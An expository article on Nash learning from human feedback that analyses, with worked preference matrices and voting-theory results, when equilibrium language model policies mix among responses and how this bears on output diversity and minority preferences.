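# Mixed-strategy Nash equilibria as language model policies: output diversity and minority preferences

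## How a language model can play a mixed strategy

Nash learning from human feedback is a family of methods for training language models on people's preferences. The more common approach reduces those preferences to a score and trains the model to maximize it. In Nash learning, two models, which may be versions of the same one, answer the same prompt, and each receives a payoff equal to the share of people who prefer its answer. Training aims at a Nash equilibrium, where neither model can gain by changing its behaviour alone. Some games have equilibria only in random play. In rock-paper-scissors, for example, every move loses to another, so an opponent can beat a player who always makes the same one. When people's preferences are circular in the same way, the equilibrium is a model that chooses at random among different answers to the same prompt, with fixed probabilities. Supporters consider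 this a benefit because models that maximize a score tend to repeat themselves and to favour what the majority likes.

### Whole responses as moves

A language model writes its answer in small units called tokens, which are whole words or fragments of words. At each step the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, given the prompt and the text so far, and the software draws one. The probability of a whole response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. If "blue" has probability 0.3 as the first token, and the marker that ends the response then has probability 0.9, the one-word answer "blue" has probability 0.27. Together, the probabilities of all possible responses up to some maximum length form a distribution. This distribution is the model's *policy* for the prompt, written π(y | x) for response y and prompt x.

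In game theory, a *pure strategy* always selects the same action, while a *mixed strategy* gives positive probability to more than one. A language model's policy is a strategy whose actions are whole responses, and the model can randomize among them without extra machinery. Liu, Long and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences*, call the outcome of training mixed when at least two distinct responses keep positive probability. This definition fits the ideal end point of training better than a real model, which normally gives every token at least a small probability and so can only approximate a pure strategy, for example by putting 99.99% on one response.

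The randomness in a mixed strategy is across repeated responses to the same prompt. Answering one user's recipe request and another's tax question differently is not mixing, since a deterministic model would do that too. Two people who send identical text have the same chance of getting each response, whatever their tastes.

A count of distinct responses can also overstate how much a policy's output varies. Formally, a response is a string, so a policy that alternates between "Paris" and "The answer is Paris" is mixed, even though every user learns the same thing. In *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) point out that generated text contains many such near-duplicates, which differ in wording, order or length but share one underlying answer. Mixing affects variety or fairness only when the responses differ in substance, for example by taking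 different positions on a disputed question or offering different plots for a story.

### Training on a score

The standard method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, starts from comparisons. People see two responses to a prompt and pick the better one. Developers then fit a *Bradley-Terry reward*, a single score r(y) for each response, chosen so that score differences predict the picks:

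share preferring y to y′ = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(y) − r(y′)))

Equal scores predict an even split, and a lead of one point predicts about 73%. Training then looks for the policy that maximizes

average reward − τ · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

The second term, the *KL penalty*, is the Kullback-Leibler divergence multiplied by the coefficient τ. The divergence is the average of log(π(y) / π_ref(y)) over responses drawn from π. It is zero when the policy matches the *reference policy* π_ref, the model before preference training, and it grows as the policy moves probability to responses that the reference policy rarely gave. A larger τ penalizes departures from the reference policy more heavily.

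Without the penalty, the first term is an average of the scores, weighted by the policy's probabilities. A weighted average cannot exceed its largest entry, so the best policy puts all its probability on the top-scoring response, however small its lead. Concentrating output on one or a few of many possible responses is called *mode collapse*. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes the problem to the objective itself and presents this as a reason why collapse persists under careful tuning. The usual remedies it lists, including a strong KL penalty, early stopping and sampling adjustments, do not change that objective's tendency to favor a single response.

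### The preference game

Nash learning uses the comparisons directly. The *preference matrix* for a prompt records the share of people who prefer the first response to the second, for every pair of responses. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which three people rank three colours. Ana's order is red, blue, green; Bob's is green, red, blue; Carla's is blue, green, red. Each entry below gives the share who prefer the row colour to the column colour, with one half on the diagonal by convention.

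| | red | blue | green |
|---|---|---|---|
| red | 1/2 | 2/3 | 1/3 |
| blue | 1/3 | 1/2 | 2/3 |
| green | 2/3 | 1/3 | 1/2 |

A majority prefers red to blue, blue to green, and green to red. This circular pattern is called a *Condorcet cycle*, and it can arise even though each of the three people has a consistent ranking. No set of scores can reproduce it, because red would have to score above blue, blue above green, and green above red. A Bradley-Terry fit gives all three colours the same score here. Maura-Rivero and colleagues argue that, in practice, chance in training would leave one colour slightly ahead, and the model would drift towards it even though the preferences don't favour it.

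A *Condorcet winner* is a response that a majority prefers to each other response in one-to-one comparisons. In a second example from the same paper, two people rank red first, green second and blue last, while three rank blue first, red second and green last. Blue is the Condorcet winner, by three to two against each rival, but the reward favours red. Halpern and colleagues explain that, with unlimited data and unrestricted scores, a Bradley-Terry fit ranks responses by their average win rate against the candidates in the comparison data. Red's average is 0.7, against 0.6 for blue, because all five people prefer red to green. Nash learning would pick blue every time, whereas maximising the reward would pick red, so neither method mixes in this case.

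To get from responses to policies, let each policy draw one response and ask a random person to choose. The average result is the *win rate* of π against π′:

P(π ≻ π′) = average of P(y ≻ y′), with y drawn from π and y′ from π′

A policy's win rate depends on two random draws, one of the responses and one of the judge, but only the first is part of the model's strategy. In the *preference game*, each player picks a policy and receives its win rate against the other player's policy as a payoff. The two payoffs add up to one. A *Nash policy* is an equilibrium policy of this game, and it wins at least half the time on average against any other policy.

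The guarantee follows from the game's symmetry and John von Neumann's minimax theorem of 1928. Let v be the highest win rate that a player can secure regardless of what the opponent does. The game treats both players alike, so the opponent can secure v too, which holds the first player to 1 − v. The theorem states that, when players may mix, the most one player can secure equals the lowest level to which the other can hold that player. Hence v = 1 − v, and v is one half. This equality can fail if players cannot mix. In the three-colour cycle, a policy that always answers "red" wins only a third of the time against "green", and the other two colours have the same weakness. A policy that answers with each colour a third of the time wins exactly half the time against any of them.

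Against an opponent who mixes evenly, though, always playing "red" also wins half the games, so the even mixture does no better. Win rate against a fixed opponent, like expected reward, is a weighted average over the pure strategies, so some pure strategy always does as well as any mixture. The benefit of mixing is instead protection against an opponent who adapts. *AI Alignment through a Game-theoretic Lens* (Cai, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) therefore separates Nash methods from Identity Preference Optimization, which also uses pairwise preferences but trains against a fixed distribution of responses, and so offers no guarantee against stronger rivals.

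Practical versions of the game usually also include a KL penalty, which lowers each player's payoff by τ times that player's divergence from the reference policy. The equilibrium of this game is the *regularized Nash policy*. Munos, Valko and colleagues (2024) proved in *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* that it exists and is unique for each τ above zero. The policy can spread its probability over several responses because people's preferences form a cycle or because the reference policy was already varied.

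### From voting theory to language models

The equilibrium began as a voting rule, which Germain Kreweras described in 1965. *Probabilistic Social Choice Based on Simple Voting Comparisons* (Fishburn, 1984) developed the idea independently. The rule uses the ballots to build a lottery over the candidates that society likes at least as well as any other lottery, then draws the winner from it. Voting theorists call this a *maximal lottery*. They usually compute it from *margins*, the share preferring the first candidate of a pair minus the share preferring the second. A margin is twice the win rate minus one, so using margins instead of win rates doesn't change the equilibrium. Kreweras's version recorded only which candidate won each pair, not by how much, which can change the lottery's probabilities.

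Brandl, Brandt and Seedig (2015), in *Consistent Probabilistic Social Choice*, list later rediscoveries of the rule by economists, mathematicians, political scientists and computer scientists. They also show that, under mild background conditions, it is the only rule that meets two requirements. First, if the rule selects the same lottery for two electorates, it must also select that lottery for the combined electorate. Second, adding variants of one candidate must not change the other candidates' probabilities, and the variants must divide their joint probability in the proportions the rule would give them if they were the only candidates. Neither requirement calls for variety, and when a Condorcet winner exists, the maximal lottery gives that candidate all the probability.

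Machine learning researchers arrived at the same object through *dueling bandits*, problems in which a program learns only from head-to-head comparisons, as when a search engine shows a user results from two rankings and observes which ones the user clicks. Most earlier algorithms assumed that some option beats all the rest. Dudík, Hofmann and colleagues (2015), in *Contextual Dueling Bandits*, dropped this assumption and proposed the "von Neumann winner", a randomized choice that beats or ties every alternative. Such a winner is guaranteed to exist only because the choice can be random.

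The decisive paper for language models was by Munos and colleagues, mostly at Google DeepMind, who named Nash learning and gave an algorithm for it. Swamy, Dann and colleagues (2024), in *A Minimaximalist Approach to Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, showed that a single policy playing against itself can approximate the same equilibrium, so training does not need two separate players. Maura-Rivero and colleagues then made the link to voting explicit by treating a language model as a voting rule that takes in people's preferences and returns a lottery over responses. They proved that the solution of the Nash objective is a maximal lottery when the prompt is fixed, the set of responses is finite and there is no KL penalty. Cai and colleagues count more than ten further training methods of this kind.

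### The three claims

Randomness was a technical necessity before the move to language models, where its supporters now present it as an advantage. They make three claims for it, and each needs its own kind of evidence.

The first claim is that Nash training keeps a model's outputs diverse. Munos and colleagues support it with a constructed example in which three types of people, in nearly equal numbers, have combined preferences that form a cycle over three responses. Reward maximization always selects a single response, and a tiny change in the population can change which one. The Nash policy gives each response about a third of the time, and the same change shifts those probabilities only slightly. The example is sound, but it was built to contain a cycle. In the same paper's experiments, Munos and colleagues trained models to summarize text and compared their win rates, using another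 language model as the judge. Those win rates measure the quality of the summaries but not their diversity.

A second claim is that Nash training resists mode collapse better than reward maximization does under the same pressure to optimize. In the sharpest version, Liu and colleagues argue that as the KL penalty shrinks towards zero, a model that fully maximizes a reward tends to collapse to a single response, while a Nash-trained model mixes unless there is a Condorcet winner. This is a theorem about ideal solutions. Swamy and colleagues offer some experimental support. In their tests with cyclic preferences, the reward-based method always settled on a deterministic policy, while theirs approached the mixture. However, they ran those tests on simulated control tasks, not language models.

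The third and strongest claim is about people. Liu and colleagues describe mixing as a way to preserve minority preferences without explicit regularization, and Swamy and colleagues write that the equilibrium never leaves a significant part of the population consistently unhappy. A model could satisfy the other two claims and still fail this one if a given minority disliked all of its varied answers.

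Swamy and colleagues motivate their approach with a population split evenly between two options. A reward model with a small error favours one option, training amplifies the error, and half the population is left unsatisfied. The game does not fix this case. Brandl and colleagues describe how, in a maximal lottery with two alternatives, every division of the probability is an equilibrium at an exact tie, including all of it on one side, while at 51 to 49 the larger group's choice receives all the probability.

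## Computing the equilibrium for one prompt

Suppose a prompt has three possible responses, *a*, *b* and *c*, which might be three positions on a disputed question. Among the model's users, 35% rank them *a*, *b*, *c*; 40% rank them *b*, *c*, *a*; and 25% rank them *c*, *a*, *b*. The first and third groups rank *a* above *b*, so 60% of users prefer *a* to *b*. The same calculation for the other pairs gives the rest of the preference matrix, where each entry is again the share of users who prefer the row's response to the column's.

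| | *a* | *b* | *c* |
|---|---|---|---|
| *a* | 50% | 60% | 35% |
| *b* | 40% | 50% | 75% |
| *c* | 65% | 25% | 50% |

So *a* beats *b* by a margin of 0.20, *b* beats *c* by 0.50, and *c* beats *a* by 0.30. This is a Condorcet cycle, but its margins are unequal, unlike those in the three-colour example.

### Solving the cycle

Every response that a Nash policy p uses must do equally well against p. No response can have a positive average margin against p, because a player could then gain by switching to it. The margin of p against itself is zero, and it is the average of the margins of the responses p uses, weighted by their probabilities. Since none of those margins is positive and their average is zero, they must all be zero.

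A policy that uses only one response cannot be an equilibrium here, since each response loses to another. A policy that uses two fails as well, because the winner of that pair does better than the loser. All three responses must therefore be in use, and each must have a margin of zero against p:

for *a*: 0.20 p(*b*) − 0.30 p(*c*) = 0

for *b*: 0.50 p(*c*) − 0.20 p(*a*) = 0

for *c*: 0.30 p(*a*) − 0.50 p(*b*) = 0

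The first equation makes p(*b*) one and a half times p(*c*), and the second makes p(*a*) two and a half times p(*c*). The ratio p(*a*) : p(*b*) : p(*c*) is therefore 5 : 3 : 2, so the Nash policy answers *a* 50% of the time, *b* 30% and *c* 20%. As a check, a model that always answers *b* wins against this policy with probability 0.5 × 40% + 0.3 × 50% + 0.2 × 75% = 50%. A model that always answers *a* or always answers *c* also wins 50% of the time.

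Solving the equations for arbitrary margins shows that in a three-response cycle, each response's probability is proportional to the margin between the other two. Here *a* gets 50% because the margin between *b* and *c* is 0.50. The three margins in this example add up to one; when they don't, each must be divided by their sum to give a probability. *An Analytical and Experimental Comparison of Maximal Lottery Schemes* (Brandl, Brandt and Stricker, 2018) gives an example with five voters and margins of three, one and one votes, where the probabilities are 3/5, 1/5 and 1/5. Kreweras's version of the rule ignores the size of each win, so it gives each response in any three-way cycle a probability of 1/3.

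The equation for *b* shows why the probability of *a* depends on how strongly *b* beats *c*. An opponent who plays *b* gains whenever the policy answers *c*, and *a* is the only response that beats *b*. The more *b* gains against *c*, the more often the policy must answer *a* to cancel that gain.

### Probabilities and popularity

Nothing in this calculation ties a response's probability to the number of people who like it best.

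| Response | Users who rank it first | Average win rate against the other two | Nash policy | Reward maximizer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *a* | 35% | 47.5% | 50% | 0% |
| *b* | 40% | 57.5% | 30% | 100% |
| *c* | 25% | 45% | 20% | 0% |

The most popular first choice, *b*, comes second in the Nash policy, well behind *a*. A policy could match first choices by picking a user at random and giving that user's favourite, which voting theorists call random dictatorship. Its answers would be in the proportions 35, 40 and 25. This policy would not be an equilibrium, because always answering *b* would beat it 52.75% of the time.

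A response can even lose probability by becoming more popular. Suppose that some of the users who rank *b*, *c*, *a*, making up 5% of all users, move *a* up to second place. The margin of *c* over *a* falls to 0.20, and the probability of *a* rises from 50% to 56%. If they then move *a* up to first place, the margin of *a* over *b* grows to 0.30, and the probability of *a* falls back to 50%, while the probability of *c*, which they now rank last, rises from 22% to 30%. Rivest and Shen (2010), in *An Optimal Single-Winner Preferential Voting System Based on Game Theory*, acknowledge this failure of monotonicity and note that a three-way cycle is enough to produce it. They still recommend the rule, because no other voting system produces winners that voters prefer on average to this rule's winners.

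The reward-based method fits a Bradley-Terry model to the same users' preferences. With evenly sampled pairs, the fit ranks responses by average win rate, so *b* comes first. Its score is about 0.27 higher than that of *a*, which predicts that 57% of users prefer *b* to *a*, but only 40% do. Without a KL penalty, the policy that maximizes this reward always answers *b*. It loses 60 to 40 to a model that always answers *a*, but ties with the Nash policy, as every response in the Nash mixture does. A head-to-head comparison of the two policies would therefore show no difference in quality, although one always gives the same answer and the other gives three.

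The reward's ranking also depends on which pairs people compared. If *c* makes up less than a fifth of the responses in the comparison data, and *a* and *b* share the rest equally, the same fit ranks *a* first. A model that predicts preferences between pairs takes both responses as input, so it stays essentially the same when the mix of responses in its training data changes. Munos and colleagues list this among the advantages of their approach.

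### The three-type example

The claim that Nash policies reflect human diversity goes back to the constructed example by Munos and colleagues, which we can now analyze with the three-cycle rule. Each of its three types of people has a firm view on one pair of responses and is evenly split on the other two pairs. The number ε measures how far the types are from being equally common.

| Type | Share of people | Firm preference |
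|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/3 − ε | y₂ over y₁ |
| 2 | 1/3 + ε/2 | y₁ over y₃ |
| 3 | 1/3 + ε/2 | y₃ over y₂ |

Since the evenly split types cancel out, the margin in each contest equals the share of the one type that cares about it. The majorities form a cycle in which y₂ beats y₁, y₁ beats y₃, and y₃ beats y₂. By the three-cycle rule, the probability of y₁ equals the margin of y₃ over y₂, which is Type 3's share. Likewise, the probability of y₂ is Type 2's share and that of y₃ is Type 1's. The Nash policy therefore gives y₁ and y₂ a probability of 1/3 + ε/2 each, and y₃ the remaining 1/3 − ε.

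These probabilities change smoothly with ε, whereas the reward maximizer switches abruptly from always answering y₂ when ε is slightly negative to always answering y₁ when it is slightly positive. Munos and colleagues conclude from this that the Nash policy is more aligned with the diversity of human preferences, because it gives close to equal probability to three responses, "one being preferred by each category of humans".

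That reading is hard to fault when the types are nearly equal in size, because each response then has a probability of about one third. It fails when the types differ in size. Type 1 favours y₂, but its share sets the probability of y₃, on which it has no firm view. Suppose that Type 1 makes up 10% of people and the other two types 45% each. The Nash policy then answers y₁ 45% of the time, y₂ 45% and y₃ 10%, so the smallest group's favourite appears more than four times as often as y₃, the favourite of a group with 45% of people. Unlike the reward maximizer, the policy still uses all three responses. But its probabilities do not match the shares of each response's supporters, and a group's favourite can become more common as the group shrinks.

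The smoothness is also specific to this example, not a general property of Nash policies. Only one type has a view on each pair, so changing the sizes of the types cannot reverse a majority. In the 35/40/25 population, a small change in preferences can reverse one. Suppose some of the users who rank *c*, *a*, *b* swap their second and third choices. If 9% of all users do so, *a* still beats *b* by 51 to 49, and the Nash policy answers *a* 61% of the time, *b* 37% and *c* 2%. If 11% do so, *b* beats *a* by 51 to 49. This makes *b* a Condorcet winner, since it now beats both rivals, and the Nash policy always answers *b*. The additional 2% of users reduce the probability of *a* from 61% to zero, although they all still rank *c* first. The reward maximizer answers *b* throughout, so it is the more stable method here.

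Khalaf, Wang and colleagues (2026) warn of this sensitivity in *Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries*, which considers a related setting where the lottery selects among whole language models. In their example, English-speaking users have a clear favourite among three models, while Spanish-speaking users have cyclic preferences. Applying the three-cycle rule to the margins in this example gives the English speakers' favourite just under half the probability when English speakers are 49% of the pool, and all of it when they are 51%.

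### More than three responses

With a longer list of responses, a computer can find the equilibrium by linear programming, a standard technique for maximizing a quantity under constraints that involve only sums and fixed multiples of the unknowns. Write M(i, j) for the margin of response i over response j. The program chooses the probabilities p(i) and a number v:

maximize v

subject to Σᵢ p(i) M(i, j) ≥ v for every response j,

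Σᵢ p(i) = 1, and p(i) ≥ 0 for every response i.

The left side of the first constraint is the policy's average margin against response j, so v is its margin against its worst opponent. Checking single responses is enough, because an opponent's mixture only averages over them. The best v is always zero, by the same symmetry that fixed the value of the preference game at one half. For the running example, the constraints are p(*a*) ≥ 2.5 p(*c*), p(*c*) ≥ ⅔ p(*b*) and p(*b*) ≥ 0.6 p(*a*). Chaining them gives p(*a*) ≥ p(*a*), so all three must hold with equality. The only solution is therefore 50% for *a*, 30% for *b* and 20% for *c*.

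The constraints are inequalities because, in longer lists, some responses lose to the equilibrium mixture and get zero probability. For example, a fourth response *d* might lose 60 to 40 to both *a* and *b* but beat *c* 65 to 35. Against *d*, the old mixture has a margin of 0.5 × 0.20 + 0.3 × 0.20 − 0.2 × 0.30 = 0.10, so it wins 55% of the time. The equilibrium therefore doesn't change, and *d* has zero probability even though it beats *c*.

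The time needed to solve the program grows only polynomially with the number of responses, as Lanctot, Larson and colleagues (2023) note in *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory*. Filling in the matrix is harder, because a thousand candidate responses make 499,500 pairs to compare. Nobody can list every response a language model might write, so in practice the exact calculation is used to check a shortlist, and training has to approximate the equilibrium beyond it.

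The equilibrium depends on the shortlist. If *a* and *b* were the only candidates, *a* would win 60 to 40 and take all the probability. Adding *c* raises *b* from zero to 30%, although no user has changed their mind about *a* and *b*. *Distortion in Online Voting* (2026) proves the general point using an equal-margin cycle, in which adding a third candidate raises the loser of a two-way race from zero to a third. Anyone who reports an equilibrium for a real prompt therefore needs to say which responses were candidates and how they were chosen.

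### Copies and near-copies

A language model can phrase one answer in many ways, so a shortlist may contain the same answer several times. For exact copies, the Nash policy has a property called *clone consistency*. If *b′* does exactly as well as *b* against *a* and *c*, then *b* and *b′* together get the 30% that *b* had alone, while *a* and *c* keep their 50% and 20%.

A Bradley-Terry reward lacks this property. If we add two exact copies of *a* to the running example and sample all pairs evenly, *c* gains two wins because it beats *a*. Its average win rate rises to 55%, while *b*'s falls to 48.75%. The reward maximizer switches from *b* to *c* only because *a* appears three times. Lanctot and colleagues show a similar distortion in Elo ratings, the chess version of the same scoring model. In their example, player A beats player C 90% of the time, but with ten copies of a third player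 in the pool, the ratings predict only 63%.

The Nash policy divides the 30% between *b* and *b′* in the same proportions as if they were the only two responses, as Brandl and colleagues require. If 51% of users prefer *b* to *b′*, then *b* gets the entire 30%. A Nash policy therefore uses only the wording that a majority prefers to every other, unless majority preferences among the wordings form a cycle.

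Exact copies are rare in practice. *Clone-Robust AI Alignment* (2025) argues that the realistic case is a response with a synonym swapped in or slightly different grammar, which people may like a little more or less. Halpern and colleagues warn that such a near-copy can change the lottery however close it is to the original. The size of the change depends on the margins. Suppose *b′* is a rewording of *b* that 51% of users prefer to *b*, and that does one percentage point better than *b* against both *a* and *c*. The new equilibrium is 52% *a*, 30% *b′* and 18% *c*. The rewording replaces *b* entirely, but the substance of the mixture barely changes.

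When two answers are nearly tied, rewording one can also change the substance of the policy's output. Suppose there are only two answers and *a* beats *b* by 50.5 to 49.5, so the Nash policy always answers *a*. A rewording of *b*, called *b′*, that gains one point against *a* would beat it by 50.5 to 49.5. If a majority also prefers *b′* to *b*, the policy always answers *b′*, and every user gets the opposite position.

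Halpern and colleagues describe a correction for reward models that gives a response less weight during fitting when many other responses are similar to it. The correction requires a numerical measure of similarity, so someone still has to decide when two texts count as the same answer. Anyone who groups responses before computing a Nash policy must make the same decision.

### Exact ties

If exactly 10% of users swap their lower choices, *a* and *b* tie and there is more than one equilibrium. Any policy that never answers *c* and answers *a* at most 62.5% of the time is an equilibrium, including the policy that always answers *b*.

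If users split evenly on every pair of responses, every policy is an equilibrium, just as in a tie between two alternatives. This limits the claim that the game itself prevents mode collapse. For example, a request for a short story may have hundreds of answers that people like equally well. A model that has collapsed onto one of those stories still wins half the time against any rival, and varying its answers among them would neither raise nor lower its win rate.

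Brandl and colleagues prove that populations with more than one equilibrium are mathematically negligible, since an arbitrarily small change in the shares can restore a single one. If the number of voters is odd and none is indifferent, the equilibrium is always unique, and Brandl, Brandt and Stricker add that it uses an odd number of responses. Uniqueness can fail in small samples with an even number of voters. Rivest and Shen simulated 10,000 elections with five candidates and 100 voters each, and only about 77% had a unique solution. Preference data for language models often has far fewer judgments per pair. If four people judge a pair on which the population is evenly divided, they split two against two 37.5% of the time. Missing data can also create ties. Khalaf and colleagues, for example, set the margin to zero for any pair that nobody has compared.

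When several equilibria exist, the result depends on the software unless the analyst specifies which one to select. The simplex method, a common way to solve linear programs, returns a corner of the set of solutions. In a complete tie, the corners are the pure strategies, so the program may return "100% *a*" and an analyst might wrongly conclude that users agree on *a*. Rivest and Shen select the equilibrium with the smallest sum of squared probabilities, which spreads the probabilities as evenly as the constraints allow. Another option is to maximize Shannon entropy, a standard measure of how spread out a distribution is.

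Both of these selection rules bring back the problem of copies. If *a* and *b* tie, each rule gives each string a probability of one half. If we add an exact copy of *a* that ties with both, each rule gives every string one third, so *a* and its copy together get two thirds. *Re-evaluating Open-ended Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2025) identifies this flaw in Shannon entropy and proposes a replacement, *affinity entropy*, that accounts for similar or redundant strategies. With exact copies, maximizing affinity entropy gives every group of copies the same total probability regardless of its size, so *a* and its copy would share one half and *b* would keep the other.

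## Checking whether the equilibrium mixes at all

When no two responses are exactly tied, knowing which response the majority prefers in each pair is enough to tell whether a Nash policy gives one response or several. Liu and colleagues proved that the policy is pure exactly when some response is a Condorcet winner, meaning that a majority prefers it to every other response. The policy then always gives that response. Without a Condorcet winner, the policy mixes at least three responses.

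### The Condorcet-winner test

Suppose a response *w* is a Condorcet winner, meaning that it wins more than half the time against every other response. Then the best reply to a model that always answers *w* is to answer *w* too, so always answering *w* is an equilibrium. It is also the only one. A Nash policy cannot lose on average to any other policy, but a policy that sometimes gives a different response loses on average to always answering *w*, because it ties when it answers *w* and loses more often than it wins when it doesn't.

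For the converse, suppose that always answering *w* is an equilibrium. Then no response beats *w*, because the opponent would switch to any response that did. Since there are no ties, *w* beats every other response, which makes it a Condorcet winner.

Two responses are never enough for a mixture, as in the 35/40/25 example, because one of them beats the other.

Testing for a Condorcet winner takes much less work than computing the equilibrium. The first two candidate responses, in any order, are compared, and the one the majority prefers is compared with the next, until the list ends. A Condorcet winner never loses a comparison, so if there is one, it must be the last response kept. That response then needs to be compared only with those it has not yet been compared with, to check that it beats them all. For a thousand candidates, this takes fewer than 2,000 comparisons, against 499,500 for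 the full matrix, although each comparison still needs enough judges to show which response the majority prefers.

### Cycles below the top

A Condorcet cycle does not guarantee that the Nash policy will mix, although it is often described as the sign that it will. Liu and colleagues give a counterexample with four responses. Each entry in its preference matrix is the percentage of people who prefer the row's response to the column's.

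| | y₁ | y₂ | y₃ | y₄ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| y₁ | 50 | 51 | 46 | 47 |
| y₂ | 49 | 50 | 51 | 48 |
| y₃ | 54 | 49 | 50 | 49 |
| y₄ | 53 | 52 | 51 | 50 |

Here y₁ beats y₂, y₂ beats y₃, and y₃ beats y₁. But y₄ beats all three, so the Nash policy always answers y₄ and the cycle has no effect.

The implication does hold in the other direction. If there is no Condorcet winner, every response loses to some other response. Because the list is finite, a path that keeps moving to a response that beats the current one must eventually revisit a response, which closes a cycle. Mixing therefore requires a cycle, and that cycle has to be at the top.

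The *Smith set* makes "at the top" precise. It is the smallest non-empty set of responses that each beat every response outside the set. In the table it contains only y₄. Liu and colleagues prove that a Nash policy never uses a response from outside this set. If a policy did, we could build one that beats it by moving that probability onto the responses it already uses inside the set, keeping their relative proportions. The two policies tie when the old one's response comes from inside the set, and the new one has the advantage when it comes from outside.

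A response can belong to the Smith set and still have zero probability in the equilibrium. This cannot happen when the set has three members, but it can when the set is larger. In the 35/40/25 example, the added response *d* belongs to the Smith set, since *a* beats *b*, *b* beats *d*, *d* beats *c*, and *c* beats *a*, but it has zero probability.

### Preferences that fit a score

If a Bradley-Terry reward describes people's preferences exactly, the Nash policy cannot mix. A majority then prefers the higher-scoring response in every direct comparison, so the top-scoring response is a Condorcet winner. Without a KL penalty, Nash training and reward maximization both produce a policy that always gives that response.

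In experiments, researchers sometimes replace human judges with a scalar reward model and turn its score differences into win rates. Unless scores tie, the resulting game has a pure equilibrium for every prompt, so any variety in the trained model's answers must have a cause other than equilibrium mixing.

The same conclusion holds for a wider class of preferences than Bradley-Terry. Liu and colleagues show that some set of scores can reproduce the direction of every majority if and only if there are no cycles, in which case a Condorcet winner exists. The two methods may still collapse to different responses, as they did for the five people choosing between red, blue and green.

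In practice they may disagree less often than that example suggests. *Theoretical Tensions in RLHF* (2025) notes that each pair of responses usually gets at most one label, so the recorded preference is all or nothing. The paper proves that a reward model trained on such data gives the highest score to the Condorcet winner, if there is one. Halpern and colleagues add that many deployed systems reduce several labels on a pair to a majority vote before fitting. The reward then ranks responses by how many pairwise contests they win, so a Condorcet winner, which wins all of them, ranks first. But the guarantee applies to the winner according to the recorded labels, and when people split 51 to 49 on a pair, a single label contradicts the majority almost half the time.

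### The odds under random rankings

To work out how often to expect a Condorcet winner, Liu and colleagues use a model in which m labelers each rank the same n responses. In the simplest case, which voting theorists call *impartial culture*, the labelers choose their rankings independently and every ranking is equally likely.

With three labelers and three responses, there are 6 × 6 × 6 = 216 equally likely combinations of rankings. In a cycle, two labelers support each of the three majority preferences. This happens only if the labelers hold three different rotations of the same circular order, as Ana, Bob and Carla did. There are two circular orders and six ways to assign the rotations of each to the labelers, so 12 combinations produce a cycle. The chance of a cycle is therefore 12/216, or 1 in 18, and a Condorcet winner exists the other 94% of the time.

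Longer lists reverse the odds. Liu and colleagues show that the probability of a Condorcet winner shrinks at the rate

n^(1 − m/⌈m/2⌉),

up to logarithmic factors, where ⌈m/2⌉ is half of m, rounded up. For three labelers this is 1/√n, for five it is n^(−2/3), and for any even number it is 1/n.

A rough argument shows where the exponent comes from. With three labelers, a response fails to win if any two of them rank the same rival above it. Suppose all three place the response around position k. Each then has about k rivals above it, and two random sets of that size, drawn from n responses, share about k²/n members. This number stays below one only if k is at most about √n. A given response reaches the top √n of one list with probability 1/√n, and of all three lists with probability n^(−3/2). Since there are n responses, the probability that one of them wins is about n^(−1/2). With m labelers,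 a response wins only if no group of ⌈m/2⌉ labelers all rank the same rival above it, and the same steps give the general formula.

The exact probability can also be calculated for three labelers. Let u₁, u₂ and u₃ be a response's positions in the three rankings, scaled so that 0 is the top and 1 the bottom. At least two labelers place a given rival above it with probability q = u₁u₂ + u₁u₃ + u₂u₃ − 2u₁u₂u₃. The chance that some response wins is then n times the average of (1 − q)^(n−1) over all positions.

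| Responses ranked by three labelers | Chance of a Condorcet winner |
|---|---|
| 3 | 94% |
| 10 | 68% |
| 100 | 26% |
| 1,000 | 9% |

Cycles somewhere in the list become common sooner. A list of 100 responses contains 33 separate triples. Each triple avoids a cycle with probability 17/18, so all of them do with probability about 15%. At least 85% of such lists therefore contain a cycle, including some that also have a Condorcet winner.

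### Small panels and large populations

Real responses differ in quality, which should make a Condorcet winner more likely. The first version of the paper, from March 2025, did not account for this because it assumed that all rankings were equally likely. The newest version, which the *Annals of Statistics* has accepted, uses a *Luce model* instead. Each response has a positive weight, and better responses have larger weights. A labeler fills first place by drawing a response with probability proportional to its weight, then removes it and draws again for second place, and so on, so better responses tend to rank higher. Liu and colleagues prove that the probability of a Condorcet winner still falls to zero at the same rate as the list grows, provided that all weights stay within a fixed range. It also falls to zero, though perhaps more slowly, if a minority of the labelers rank in an entirely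 different way.

This result depends on the number of labelers staying fixed, so it supports mixing less strongly than it seems to. Under a Luce model, a labeler ranks response i above response j with probability λᵢ / (λᵢ + λⱼ), where λᵢ is the weight of response i. This is the Bradley-Terry formula. In a large population, the share of labelers who rank i above j approaches this probability, so the response with the largest weight is the Condorcet winner.

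If one of 100 responses has weight 2 and the other 99 have weight 1, two thirds of the population prefer the heavier response to any given rival, and the Nash policy always gives it. If only three labelers rank the responses, the chance that a Condorcet winner exists is below 30%. With 201 labelers, the heavier response is the Condorcet winner with a probability above 99.9%. The population's preferences are the same in both cases, so the cycles in the small panel come from asking too few people.

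For a deployed model, the relevant number of voters is closer to the size of the population, because a preference model trained on many labelers' choices is meant to estimate the population's preference shares. A panel of three is relevant only if its votes alone define the game.

Impartial culture avoids a dominant response by giving every response the same weight, but it produces near-ties in a large population. If a million users ranked responses entirely at random, almost every pair would split within a tenth of a percentage point of 50–50. The equilibrium would probably mix over many responses, but a model that always gave the same answer would lose by a very small margin.

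The assumption that weights stay within a fixed range is also stronger than it looks. It requires that, as the list of responses grows, it keeps including new ones comparable in quality to the best. Language models can produce these by rewording good answers, but in a Luce model each labeler's opinion of a response is independent of their opinion of its paraphrase. In practice, people who reject a position usually reject it in other words too. If a thousand strings express only ten positions, as they may, ten is the better value of n for judging diversity.

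The paper's simulations test only mild differences in quality. They give a single response a weight up to 1.65 times that of the others, so at most 62% of people prefer it to any given rival. They confirm the predicted rate for lists of 100 to 400 responses and panels of three to six labelers.

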